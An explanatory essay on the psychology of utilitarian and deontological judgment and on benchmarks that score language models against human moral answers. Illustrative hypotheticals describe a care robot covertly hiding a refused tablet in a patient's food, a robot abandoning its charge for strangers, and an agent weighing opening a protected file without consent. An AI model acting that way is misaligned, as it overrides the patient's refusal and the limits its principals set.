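Psychologists have long tested people's moral judgment with imaginary cases, in which a bad decision hurts nobody, much as a robot's makers might test a robot. Many of these cases are sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several others. If only the number of deaths matters, a utilitarian has to accept the harm, so the dilemmas seemed like a simple way to measure how utilitarian people are. The answer helps determine whether a robot that always tried to produce the most welfare would be copying human judgment or overruling it.

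### The switch and the footbridge

In the *Switch* dilemma, which goes back to the British philosopher Philippa Foot, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In *Footbridge*, which the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous, the bystander can again sacrifice one person to save five, but only by pushing a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path.

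In 2020, Edmond Awad and colleagues published the answers of 70,000 people in 42 countries. Averaged across countries, 81 per cent approved of diverting the trolley and 51 per cent approved of pushing the man. In a third dilemma, *Loop*, 72 per cent approved of diverting the trolley, although the side track leads back towards the five, so diverting it saves them only because it hits the one man and stops. The three dilemmas ranked in much the same order everywhere, though the level of support varied. The participants were volunteers who had found the survey online, so the percentages may not hold for whole populations.

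A utilitarian would approve of all three sacrifices, and someone who thinks killing is always wrong would approve of none. Many people evidently hold neither view. Joshua Greene, an American psychologist and philosopher, explained the pattern with a dual-process theory. A quick, emotional process makes people recoil from harming someone and leads to deontological judgments, while slower, effortful reasoning leads to utilitarian ones. On this account, the thought of pushing a man to his death sets off a strong emotional reaction that few people override. Hitting a switch hardly sets off that reaction, so they judge by the number of lives saved.

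The first evidence came from brain scans that Greene and his colleagues published in 2001. According to *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025), dilemmas like Footbridge produced more activity in areas that researchers then associated with emotion, and dilemmas like Switch produced more in areas involved in working memory. People were also slow to approve of harm in dilemmas like Footbridge, as if they had to overcome something first.

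Quinlan and Cohen object that the scans compared types of dilemma, not types of answer. The scans showed that Footbridge is more upsetting than Switch, but not that people who would push the man use a different part of the brain from people who wouldn't. The timing result has also looked weaker since 2009, when Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that it depended on a few dilemmas in which almost everyone quickly rejected the harm. Better evidence came from a 2007 study by Michael Koenigs and colleagues. Six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region important for emotion, approved of Footbridge-type sacrifices more often than other people did.

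### Does thinking make people more utilitarian?

The philosopher Guy Kahane points out in *On the Wrong Track* that the dual-process theory makes two claims: automatic, emotional processes produce deontological judgments, and controlled reasoning produces utilitarian ones. Either could be true without the other. The evidence from brain-damaged patients supports the first claim but does not show that reasoning leads people to utilitarian judgments.

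If deliberation makes people more utilitarian, as Greene proposes, they should give fewer utilitarian answers when something stops them from thinking. Researchers have tested this by making participants memorise patterns of dots while they answered, keeping them awake all night, or giving them only a few seconds. Others have told participants to think carefully. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined 68 such studies with about 14,000 participants. The average effect was 0.06 of a standard deviation in the direction Greene predicted, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. With an effect of that size, a random person from the group with more opportunity to think would be more utilitarian than a random person from the other group about 52 per cent of the time.

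Even that estimate may be too high. Small studies with results that contradicted the theory seemed to be missing from the journals, and when Rehren corrected for this, the effect fell to −0.02. A defender of the theory could reply that distracting people for a few minutes may not stop them from thinking. In the studies that confirmed the manipulation had worked, the effect was significant but still small, at 0.11. One of the largest studies, *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, had 1,100 people answer either under time pressure or after a delay, and found no significant effect on their moral judgments.

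Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The intuitive greater good*, had participants answer each moral dilemma twice, first quickly while doing a memory task, and then with as much time as they liked. In more than 70 per cent of the cases where the final answer was utilitarian, the first answer had been utilitarian too. The idea of saving more lives had occurred to most of these people immediately, so they were not using deliberation to correct a deontological impulse.

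The choice of dilemmas may also have created some of the original pattern. Most people find it obvious that one may tell a white lie to spare somebody pain, and insisting on honesty takes some effort, so in that case the utilitarian answer is the intuitive one. In *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023), Greene concedes that the dilemmas do not set a fast process against a slow one. He still maintains, mainly because of the patients with brain damage, that they set emotion against reason, but he says the theory "needs revision".

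### What one "utilitarian" answer can mean

Someone who says she would push the man in front of the trolley may have weighed the lives impartially, as a utilitarian would. She may also have little aversion to hurting people, or have picked an answer at random. Daniel Bartels and David Pizarro found in 2011 that people who approved of such sacrifices tended to score higher on psychopathy, a trait that does not suggest concern for general welfare. A utilitarian might also refuse to push because she doubts that a man's body can stop a trolley.

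In 2013, Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski applied a method called process dissociation to this problem. Participants judge two versions of each dilemma. In an example that Patil and colleagues give, scientists experiment on animals to find either a life-saving drug or a cream that keeps skin smooth. Concern for consequences counts against the harm only in the case of the cream, whereas aversion to harm counts against it in both. The model assumes that concern for consequences decides the answer with probability U. When it doesn't, aversion to harm decides it with probability D. If neither does, the person accepts the harm. This gives

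share of pointless harms rejected = U + (1 − U) × D

share of useful harms rejected = (1 − U) × D

If Clara rejects harm in 80 per cent of the cases where it does no net good and in 50 per cent of those where it does, U is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. D is then 0.50/(1 − 0.30), or about 0.71. Dan rejects very little:

| | Pointless harm rejected | Useful harm rejected | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 80% | 50% | 0.30 | 0.71 |
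| Dan | 20% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.11 |

By this measure, Clara cares three times as much as Dan about consequences. But on an ordinary set of sacrificial dilemmas, which contains only useful harms, she gives the "utilitarian" answer only half the time. Dan gives it 90 per cent of the time because he doesn't mind harm very much.

*Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) reports eight studies that used both ordinary dilemmas and process dissociation. With ordinary dilemmas, the evidence for a link between people's scores on measures of reasoning and their judgments was inconclusive. With process dissociation, people who reasoned more or better tended to score higher on U (utilitarian inclination) but no differently on D (deontological inclination). Because people may overrate their own thinking in questionnaires,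 four of the studies instead measured how far participants relied on model-based learning.

These findings concern differences between people, so they are compatible with Rehren's. Someone who enjoys reasoning may have learned to weigh harms and benefits years ago, and a memory task won't undo that habit. When Rehren analyzed only the experiments that allowed process dissociation, the effect on U was 0.11, again not significant. The kind of thinking also seems to matter, since three studies in *Bright mind, moral mind?* found no relation between intelligence and approval of sacrifice in ordinary dilemmas.

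One weakness of process dissociation, Quinlan and Cohen point out, is that it makes no allowance for mistakes. It assumes that whenever concern for consequences is at work, the person gives the answer that concern favours. A perfect utilitarian who presses the wrong key one time in ten would reject 90 per cent of pointless harms and 10 per cent of useful ones. Her score for concern for consequences (U) would be 0.80, and her score for aversion to harm (D) would be 0.10/0.20, or 0.50, which suggests a substantial aversion that she doesn't have. Low values of D are safer to interpret when U is also low, because the same mistakes then affect D less.

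A later method, the CNI model, estimates people's sensitivity to consequences, their sensitivity to moral norms, and their general preference for doing nothing. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes three experiments in which Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Gawronski used the model, with 917 participants in total. Some participants had to think about the reasons for their answers, and others had to rely on intuition. Thinking about reasons made participants more sensitive to norms in all three experiments, but more sensitive to consequences in only one.

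Thinking about reasons strengthened people's deontological judgments, which suggests that these judgments are not just quick emotional reactions. But the study did not control which reasons people thought of, and many may have thought of a rule they learned as children, since a rule is easier to put into words than a calculation.

### Using people and helping strangers

Sacrificial dilemmas test only one part of utilitarianism. A utilitarian must sometimes harm one person to help others, and must also count a stranger's welfare as much as her own or her child's. To measure both, Kahane, Jim Everett and colleagues published the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale in 2018. People rate how strongly they agree with nine statements. Four measure *instrumental harm*, the willingness to hurt or oppress some people when that is necessary for the greater good. The other five measure *impartial beneficence*,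 for example whether one must give up one's own leg if that is the only way to save a stranger's life.

Utilitarianism combines impartial beneficence with acceptance of instrumental harm, but the two attitudes go together only weakly in the general population. Knowing that a woman gives away a large part of her income barely helps predict whether she would push the man off the bridge. People who endorse impartial beneficence tend to feel more concern for others and a stronger sense of belonging to humanity as a whole, while those who accept instrumental harm tend to have more psychopathic traits.

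*Contrasting two models of utilitarian reasoning* tested 275 older adults and found that more emotional people were less inclined to approve of utilitarian judgments, as the dual-process theory predicts. It also found partial support for the two-part model. The study covered three areas in which utilitarianism clashes with common sense: the freedom to put oneself first, special duties to people such as family, and rights against being harmed.

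Natural selection could plausibly explain low scores on either part. Kin selection and reciprocity favour helping relatives and associates over strangers. Partner choice may have favoured people who refuse to use others as tools, since a hunter would be safer without a companion who might sacrifice him to save more people. *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* cites several studies suggesting that deontological behaviour makes people look more trustworthy and helps them attract mates. Awad and colleagues also found less approval of sacrifice in countries where people find it hard to form new relationships. People who cannot easily replace their friends may be more careful not to alarm them, but this is a guess, because such countries differ in many other ways.

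### Rules as shortcuts

People usually follow rules against killing, lying and stealing, but they make exceptions. A utilitarian can explain this by treating the rules as shortcuts to good outcomes. Mill compared them to the almanac sailors carry so they don't have to work out the positions of the stars at sea. In *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’*, participants learned an arbitrary rule for choosing which group of hostages to save. They applied it when the groups were the same size but preferred the larger group when the rule meant saving fewer people. However, they had little reason to follow that rule, since it didn't protect anyone.

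Contractualists hold that the right rules are those that people would agree to under suitable conditions. Levine, Chater and colleagues, in *Resource-rational contractualism*, turn this into a theory of how people think. Ideally, everyone affected by a decision would negotiate. That usually takes too long, so people imagine the negotiation, weigh each person's welfare, or follow a rule that the negotiation would have produced. On this theory, what psychologists call utilitarian and deontological thinking are both quicker ways to approximate the agreement that people would have negotiated.

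Human moral reasoning does not lead to maximum welfare. Suppose Eve and Frank have to divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to her and $2 to him. Total benefit is greatest, at $20, if Frank gets all ten, but Eve has no reason to agree. A standard solution in bargaining theory, proposed by the mathematician John Nash, instead maximises the product of their gains. If each gets five tokens, Eve gains $5 and Frank $10, so the product is 50. Moving one token from Eve to Frank raises the total from $15 to $16 but lowers the product to 48. Levine and colleagues cite experiments in which people divided resources much as the Nash solution predicts and considered the result fair.

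Their theory also explains why people sometimes abandon the rules. For example, following a rule might yield a benefit of 10 and take 1 unit of effort, while working out what everyone would accept yields 12 and takes 4. Following the rule is then better, with a net benefit of 9 rather than 8. If the stakes are ten times higher and the effort stays the same, working it out is better, with a net benefit of 116 rather than 99. In *resource rational moral judgment*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2023) found that people did rely more on effortful reasoning, and less on a general rule, as the stakes rose. The evidence for language models was mixed.

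Lloyd, in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, argues that the theory has trouble explaining why people think they have duties to animals and future generations, since neither can take part in a negotiation. Levine and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with people who have little or nothing to bargain with, such as the very poor, whom many people nevertheless believe to have basic rights. Patients with dementia are in much the same position. Lieder, Cheung and Maier, in *What is Morality for?*, propose a form of consequentialism as an alternative to contractualism. Their proposal highlights a further difficulty, which is that a theory on which people save effort by using shortcuts is compatible with almost any view of what the shortcuts are meant to achieve. The token case can distinguish between two such views, but a rule against stealing cannot, because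 it serves welfare and agreement equally well.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that AI systems use the same set of shortcuts. They tested the idea on four language models with 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file when the colleague who owns it can't be reached. In the easy cases, breaking the rule would benefit only the one who broke it, while in the hard cases it would benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects, so she would presumably have consented.

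The models did almost perfectly on the easy cases with any of the instructions. When the researchers told them to apply rules, they wrote little but often failed on the hard cases. Telling them to simulate a negotiation led them to get nearly everything right, but they also wrote the most. When they were told to choose between the two methods based on the stakes and how unusual the case was, they were highly accurate and wrote less than when they simulated a negotiation every time.

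However, the researchers wrote the correct answers themselves, using the contractualist ideal, so models unsurprisingly did well when they had to reason as contractualists. A utilitarian or a deontologist might have marked some answers differently. The experiment shows that a model can change its method to suit the case, but whether it should aim at what people would agree to is a moral question.

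### Does evolution discredit only one side?

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer, who is a utilitarian, argued in 2005 that findings like Greene's should change what people believe about morality. Greene has made similar arguments. They amount to a selective version of debunking:

1. People reject pushing the man because of an emotional reaction to violence at close quarters.
2. Selection would have produced that reaction whether or not closeness matters morally, since for most of human history people could only hurt one another at close quarters.
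3. Whether someone kills with his hands or with a switch makes no moral difference.
4. So the reaction is no evidence that pushing is wrong.
5. The judgment that five deaths are worse than one does not come from such a reaction, so it survives.

Selim Berker, a philosopher at Harvard, replied in 2009 that the science adds nothing to this argument. The argument discredits the reaction by claiming that closeness makes no moral difference, and people reach that claim by thinking about morality, not by scanning brains or studying evolution. Anyone who accepts the claim can dismiss the reaction without knowing where it came from.

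Greene can answer that experiments show what people are reacting to, which they often don't know themselves. In one of his studies, about twice as many people approved of dropping the man through a trapdoor with a switch as approved of pushing him. Few would defend that difference once they saw it, but they could remove the inconsistency by condemning the trapdoor too. Closeness also doesn't explain every difference in approval. In the study by Awad and colleagues, approval fell from 81 per cent in Switch to 72 per cent in Loop, though nobody touches anyone in either. In Loop the man's death is what saves the five, and many philosophers think that using a person in that way matters morally.

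Kahane argued in 2011 that Singer's debunking argument also applies to beliefs that utilitarians rely on. Utilitarians believe that pain is bad, and selection would have made people believe that whether or not it was true. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer replied that selection could hardly have favoured equal concern for everyone, so people must have arrived at that principle by reason. This is a good defence of impartiality but, as Kahane has pointed out, the principle that everyone's welfare counts equally doesn't define welfare. To apply it, a utilitarian still needs beliefs about pain and happiness that evolution influenced as much as it influenced the horror of pushing someone. The results of Bago and De Neys are a further problem for the debunking argument, since the wish to save the greater number also seems to be a quick intuition.

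Greene's other argument depends less on evolution. He compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. Moral emotions, like automatic settings, work well in situations for which genes, culture or experience have prepared them. People have little experience with runaway trolleys or climate change, so Greene thinks they should switch to manual mode, by which he means cost-benefit reasoning. His advice to distrust gut reactions to unfamiliar problems seems sound. But people can also reason about which rules everybody could accept, and in Ng's experiments, the participants who thought about reasons moved towards norms more reliably than towards consequences.

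The findings give some grounds to doubt particular intuitions, especially those that depend on whether one pushes or pulls, but they don't show that clear thinking leads people to utilitarianism. In *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Conway and Kahane discuss what the dilemmas can teach researchers, and Conway accepts that the dilemmas don't reveal whether ordinary people are utilitarians or deontologists.

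### Building machines on consequentialism

Della Foresta (2020), in *Consequentialism and Machine Ethics*, recommends consequentialism for machines on other grounds. Consequentialism is the family of theories, including utilitarianism, which hold that an act is right if it has the best consequences. Della Foresta thinks a machine's ethics must be computable and give consistent answers. Consequentialism seems to him to meet both requirements because it reduces every choice to one comparison. Duties can conflict, and a machine that followed them would then have no way to choose between them.

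His example is a crowded motorway on which two self-driving cars can communicate. Car A has five occupants, car B has one, and another vehicle is about to hit A. If A brakes or accelerates, it may cause a pile-up. If B drives off the road, A can move into the space and its five occupants escape. Since this plan saves the most people, both cars are obliged to follow it. He adds that the plan fails if B's manufacturer has programmed it to protect its own occupant, a feature that might well help sell the car.

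Conflicting duties are a less serious problem than he suggests. The Andersons' care robot has three duties and always chooses an action, because a learned principle settles conflicts between them. Consequentialism also has conflicts, which arise when someone has to measure the consequences. For example, a designer has to decide how much a coaxed patient's humiliation counts against her health. Once that is decided, the machine will be consistent, but a fixed ranking of duties would also make it consistent.

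Della Foresta also thinks consequentialism suits machines because they have functions to perform, and therefore goals. But a lock also has a function, which it performs by staying shut, however much good opening it might do. To the worry that no machine could foresee all the consequences of its actions, he answers that it could use rules of thumb, as people do, and concentrate on effects that are near in space and time. The machine would then be following rules most of the time, and two of its rules may conflict in the very situations he wanted a single principle to handle.

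Contractualism can sometimes support the same decision. If the six occupants did not know which car they would be in, each would have a five in six chance of being in A. A policy of sacrificing the smaller number would cut everyone's risk of death from five in six to one in six, so they would all have reason to accept it. A nurse who drives to work alone every day would have less reason to accept it, because she would nearly always be in the car with fewer people. The consequentialist case for the policy does not depend on her agreement.

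Such a car would also depart from the judgments of many people around it, since about half of Awad's participants would not push the man. This is no objection to the car if those people are mistaken, and the purpose of machine ethics might be to improve on human judgment. But someone would have to show that they are mistaken, and neither the arguments from psychology and evolution nor the convenience of a single principle for programmers establishes that they are.

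People might also trust the machine less, and a careful consequentialist would include that in the calculation. Suppose a patient refuses a heart tablet, and a care robot could crush it into her yoghurt. The drug would do her 10 units of good, but if she found out, she would stop accepting food from the robot, which would do 50 units of harm. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, the expected harm is 5 units, so the robot hides the tablet. If the chance is three in ten, the expected harm is 15 units, so it doesn't. Most people would say that the robot should not hide the tablet in either case, because the patient is entitled to refuse it. A designer could give her refusal a very large weight, but a weight large enough to rule out hiding the tablet at any odds would in effect be a deontological rule.

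Impartial beneficence would cause a different problem. A robot that a daughter bought to look after her mother might spend its afternoons helping three needier neighbours instead. Everett and colleagues found in 2018 that people prefer friends and spouses who favour those close to them, but don't show the same preference when choosing political leaders. People's preferences for robots may also depend on the robot's job. A hospital that wants its robot to share out a scarce drug impartially could use cost-benefit reasoning to choose who gets it, but would still have to decide whether the robot may take a tablet from one patient's bedside to save two others.

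## Scoring machines against human moral judgment

A hospital could ask its nurses and then the robot about the case of the bedside tablet, and see how often the answers match. Researchers test language models in much the same way. They score a model by how closely it reproduces moral content, meaning the judgments people now make.

### Scenarios, answers and a scoring rule

Scenarios for such a test can come from philosophers, psychologists' questionnaires or online forums, or they can be newly generated. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to write 50 stories from templates, each in eight versions. The versions differ in whether the harm is a necessary means to the good outcome or a side effect, and in whether it was avoidable or would have happened anyway. Comparing versions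 of the same story shows what an answer depends on. Both people and the two models tested, GPT-4 and Claude 2, rated harm as less permissible when it was a means or when it was avoidable.

Next she needs human answers. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* points out that a surprising number of tests are presented as measuring human-like performance without any human data, because their makers decide what the right answers are. The number of people asked also matters. If 60 per cent of all nurses would approve of an act, a random panel of 20 will typically miss that figure by about 11 percentage points, and a majority of the panel could disapprove. With a panel of 400, the typical error is about 2 points.

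The scoring rule determines which model looks most human. If 60 per cent of people approve of an act, a model that always approves matches the majority view, while one that approves at random 60 per cent of the time matches the split in opinion.

| Scoring rule | Always approves | Approves 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority | 100% | 60% |
| Agreement with a randomly chosen person | 60% | 52% |
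| Error in the share who approve | 40 points | 0 points |

The first model gets a perfect score for agreeing with the majority, although it misstates the human distribution by 40 points. The second reproduces the distribution perfectly but scores lower on both measures of agreement. A researcher who wants a model to stand in for survey respondents should prefer the second, but a patient should not, because a robot that followed it would hide tablets in her yoghurt one time in ten, matching the one nurse in ten who would do so.

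Correlation, another common measure, can also overstate how closely a model's moral judgments match people's. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), which disputes that models can replace human participants, cites an earlier finding that GPT-3.5's moral ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with people's. This means that the two sets of ratings rise and fall together, but they can still differ in size. If people rate three acts at −1, 0 and 1, and a model rates them at −4, 0 and 4, the correlation is 1.

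Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave four models scenarios from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The models mostly favoured the same choices as people, such as saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but they tended to be uncompromising where people had only a mild preference. All four models are now long out of date.

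### MoralBench and the theory behind it

Evolutionary theory can influence which questions a test asks. Moral Foundations Theory, which Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists developed, holds that natural selection prepared people to respond to a few kinds of moral issue, and that cultures build their different moralities on these foundations. The original five were care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and liberty was added later. Disgust, for instance, would have protected our ancestors from disease, and may explain why people condemn some harmless acts.

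The standard questionnaire for moral foundations theory has 30 items. People rate from 0 to 5 how relevant a consideration is to right and wrong in half of the items, and how much they agree with a moral statement in the other half. *MoralBench* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapted the questionnaire for language models, along with a set of one-sentence descriptions of possible wrongs. The psychologists who wrote those descriptions chose events that could happen in a small group because they thought human moral intuitions evolved in such groups. The benchmark's tasks are therefore based partly on a hypothesis about human evolution.

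In one part of MoralBench, the model agrees or disagrees with a statement. If H is the average human score for the statement, the model earns H points for agreeing and 5 − H for disagreeing. For a statement with an average of 2.73, agreeing earns 2.73 points and disagreeing earns 2.27, so the answer barely affects the score. That seems sensible if everyone is lukewarm about the statement, but the same average could also mean that about half of people strongly agree and half strongly disagree, and the rule doesn't distinguish the two cases. A model that answers at random earns an average of 2.5 points per statement regardless of the human scores, and the published tables don't include this baseline.

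In the other part, the model gets two statements and earns a point for picking the one with the higher average human rating. One pair consists of the view that people shouldn't do disgusting things even if nobody is harmed (3.23) and the view that some acts are wrong because they are unnatural (2.15). A utilitarian would reject both, so she could earn the point only by guessing which one other people rate higher.

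The two parts ranked the models very differently on the questionnaire items:

| Model | Agreeing or disagreeing | Choosing between statements |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | 58.5 | 8.0 |
| GPT-4 | 56.6 | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.7 | 12.4 |
| Zephyr | 54.2 | 8.2 |
| Gemma-1.1 | 49.9 | 9.6 |

These scores are now only of historical interest, since nobody would choose between these models today. But LLaMA-2's results are still instructive because it came first in one part and last in the other. Ji and colleagues suggest that some models had learned to recognise moral keywords without grasping the principles. That may be so, but the gap could also arise because the two scoring rules reward different things.

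If Moral Foundations Theory is wrong, the effect on MoralBench depends on which part is wrong. If people learn the foundations from their culture and inherit none of them, every score stays the same, because the calculation uses only survey averages. But there would be no basis for claiming that the test covers something all humans share, and a model's score would describe how closely it resembles the people surveyed.

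A mistake in the list of foundations would do more damage. Curry and colleagues derived seven cooperative behaviours from evolutionary theory. These include respect for property, which is not on the list of foundations, and none of them corresponds to the sanctity foundation. A test based on their theory would not need questions about disgusting acts, and might rank the models in a different order. Even splitting one foundation in two, as psychologists did with fairness in a later version of the questionnaire, changes how much each topic counts towards the total score.

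The theory could also be right about people and still fail for machines. Adding up someone's answers about sanctity makes sense because a person who agrees with one such statement tends to agree with the others. A model may not show that pattern, and its answers may depend on which character it is playing. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one assigned persona raised a model's scores for authority and purity, while another lowered its scores on most foundations. This suggests that a model's scores partly reflect the short persona description it was given.

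### Utilitarian statements

In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which consists of nine statements about impartial beneficence and instrumental harm. They did not assume that any answer was correct, and compared the models' average agreement, from 1 to 7, with that of 282 lay people from the study that introduced the scale. Each model rated every statement 60 times, ten times for each of six versions of the instructions. Some versions reversed the numbering so that a preference for high numbers would cancel out.

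Five of the 30 averages were too erratic to use. Of the remaining models, ten of 14 endorsed impartial beneficence significantly more than people did, and nine of 11 were significantly less willing to accept instrumental harm. A utilitarian would score high on both, so most of the models resembled neither utilitarians nor the general public. Some of the largest models did not fit the pattern on beneficence:

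| | Impartial beneficence | Instrumental harm |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people | 3.65 | 3.31 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 5.82 | 1.65 |
| GPT-4 | 3.64 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.15 | 1.53 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.13 | 2.97 |

Training is a likelier explanation for the generosity of most models than their lack of an evolutionary past. A program has no relatives to favour, but this does not explain why Google's Gemini became much less generous from one version to another. Newer models may well give different answers again.

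The significance tests also make the results look firmer than they are, because a model's 300 answers on beneficence came from only five statements and are far from independent. Marraffini and colleagues therefore added 90 new statements, which GPT-4 drafted and three experts checked. Nine models answered these much as they had answered the originals, but no human sample answered them, so the larger set cannot show how models differ from people. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses it to measure how similar two models are, on a scale where a pair answering at random scores about 49.5 per cent. A score of 60 per cent is therefore only about ten points above chance.

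### Biases that models amplify

People's answers to moral questions also contain biases, and models can exaggerate them. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 realistic dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to several models, including versions of GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. They asked the models sometimes for advice and sometimes to answer as a participant would. When self-interest conflicted with the common good, the models were more altruistic than people. When a moral rule conflicted with cost-benefit reasoning, the models showed a stronger bias than people toward doing nothing, known as omission bias.

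A second study, with nearly 500 people, found the same omission bias. It also found that all the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, a bias that people did not share. Suppose a model answers "no" 80 per cent of the time. If it is asked whether the care robot should keep reminding the patient, 20 per cent of its answers will favour reminding her, but if it is asked whether the robot should stop, 80 per cent will. A test-maker who used only one wording would mistake this bias for a firm moral view.

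Asking the question both ways and averaging the answers gives 50 per cent. This removes the bias from the score, but a user who asks only once will still get a biased answer. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* quotes Maier's warning not to rely uncritically on such advice, however compelling it sounds.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models changed their answers when the options were relabeled from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgments cannot stand. That conclusion is too sweeping for studies that varied the wording and averaged the results, but the finding is a good reason to distrust scores from a single prompt.

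Omission bias raises a different problem, because people have it too. If models are scored against human answers, a model with no omission bias will score lower than one with as much as the average person. This scoring rewards models for matching a fault that many people would want to correct in themselves.

*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) illustrates another difficulty. The researchers gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet dilemmas in the same words that earlier studies had used with people. Occasionally a model declined to answer because it had no moral preferences, and the researchers told it to choose an option anyway. They needed an answer to compare with the human ones, but the refusal might have been the most useful result for someone deciding whether to use the model as an adviser.

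### The Moral Turing Test

In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed the Moral Turing Test, which requires no list of approved answers. It adapts Alan Turing's original test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In the moral version, the conversation is about morality, and the machine passes if the judge cannot identify it more often than chance.

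DeBaets (2014) explains in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?* that Allen and his colleagues saw problems with their own proposal. People often act immorally and might not accept the same conduct from a machine. A machine could also fail by behaving too well, if its patience revealed that it was a machine. Allen's group therefore considered a comparative version, in which judges say whether the human or the machine is less moral. The machine passes if judges don't pick it more often than the human.

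The original and comparative versions of the Moral Turing Test can give opposite results. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues showed 299 American adults pairs of moral evaluations, one by a person and one by GPT-4. At first the participants assumed that people had written both, and they rated GPT-4's as better on almost every quality, including virtue and trustworthiness. When then asked to identify the computer's evaluations, they did better than chance. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the original one. Participants may have recognized its answers because they were better than people expect from one another. The style of the answers may also have helped, since the researchers had not told GPT-4 to pretend to be human.

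People judge an answer differently when they know or suspect its source. In *The Moral Turing Test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2024), 230 people judged answers to moral dilemmas by humans and by language models. They agreed with the models' answers more often overall, but were less likely to agree with any answer they believed a machine had written. A journal published the research in 2026 as *A moral Turing test*, but the models it describes are two early versions of GPT-3.5 rather than current systems.

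These trials show that people can prefer a machine's moral prose to a person's when they don't know who wrote it. They are weaker evidence that the machine's judgments are better. Each answer in the research by Garcia and colleagues came with a written justification, and a fluent justification can lead people to agree with a poor decision. The judges also never saw how the writers behaved.

### Is there a right answer to score against?

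LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that a benchmark for ethics is impossible. A benchmark for recognising chairs works because each picture either contains a chair or doesn't. A benchmark for ethics would need similar facts about which decisions are right, and philosophers disagree about whether there are any. Surveys such as the Moral Machine record only what people say they would accept. Inferring from this what a car ought to do is the step from "is" to "ought" that Hume warned about.

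They also think that dilemmas make bad test questions, because philosophers design them so that plausible theories conflict. That conflict makes dilemmas useful for examining the theories. Foot used the trolley case in her writing on abortion so that readers could think about the principle without their settled opinions getting in the way, not to find out what trolley drivers should do.

The objection about dilemmas is convincing, but the one about moral facts goes too far. English spelling is only a convention, yet teachers can still mark a spelling test. Similarly, a hospital can score a robot against the hospital's rules on refusals without settling whether moral realism is true. But the score measures conformity to those rules, and LaCroix and Luccioni could fairly say that this is their point. They recommend talking about values instead of ethics because it invites the question of whose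 values they are.

Their last argument applies even if there are moral facts. No test can include every unusual situation, and in ethics a mistake in a rare case may kill somebody. Driving examiners have the same problem and still issue licences, because they assume that someone who copes with twenty junctions has learned something that will help at the next. Researchers can investigate whether the same assumption holds for a language model.

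*Benchmarking Machine Ethics* (Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan, 2026) calls on the field to build a shared benchmark and sets out four challenges it has to meet. Test-makers rarely say whether they are testing a machine's ability to judge an option, compare options or choose one. They also seldom say whether the machine will act on its answer or advise a person who will, which matters because the right act for a nurse may be wrong for a robot in the same situation. They need to identify which considerations, such as privacy or dignity, a machine took into account, and whether it can give them as reasons. Finally, they have to allow for more than one acceptable answer, since people and cultures weigh those considerations differently.

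Dennis and colleagues add that many people considering such machines for everyday life care less about hard dilemmas than about basic competence, such as whether a household robot will leave its task to stop a child from falling downstairs. Easy cases also avoid much of LaCroix and Luccioni's objection, because almost nobody disputes the answer. Even with easy cases, a result can become outdated, because companies keep updating their chatbots and the same name may refer to a system that behaves differently a month later. Dennis and colleagues recommend recording the version, date and settings, and repeating the test to measure how much the answers have changed.

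### Judgment and conduct

Dennis and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a chatbot to turn a photograph of his former partner into pornography. The chatbot has made a moral judgment if it can tell him that this is wrong, and a moral decision if it refuses. Benchmarks for language models mostly test moral judgment.

People's answers to moral dilemmas can differ from what they do. In 2018, the Belgian psychologist Dries Bostyn and colleagues told participants that five mice were about to receive a painful electric shock, which they could redirect to one other mouse by pressing a button. No mouse was shocked. Of the participants facing real cages, 84 per cent pressed the button, while 66 per cent of those who only imagined the situation said they would. Participants' answers to ordinary sacrificial dilemmas did not predict whether they would press the button. A machine that matched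 people's stated judgments could therefore still fail to match their actions.

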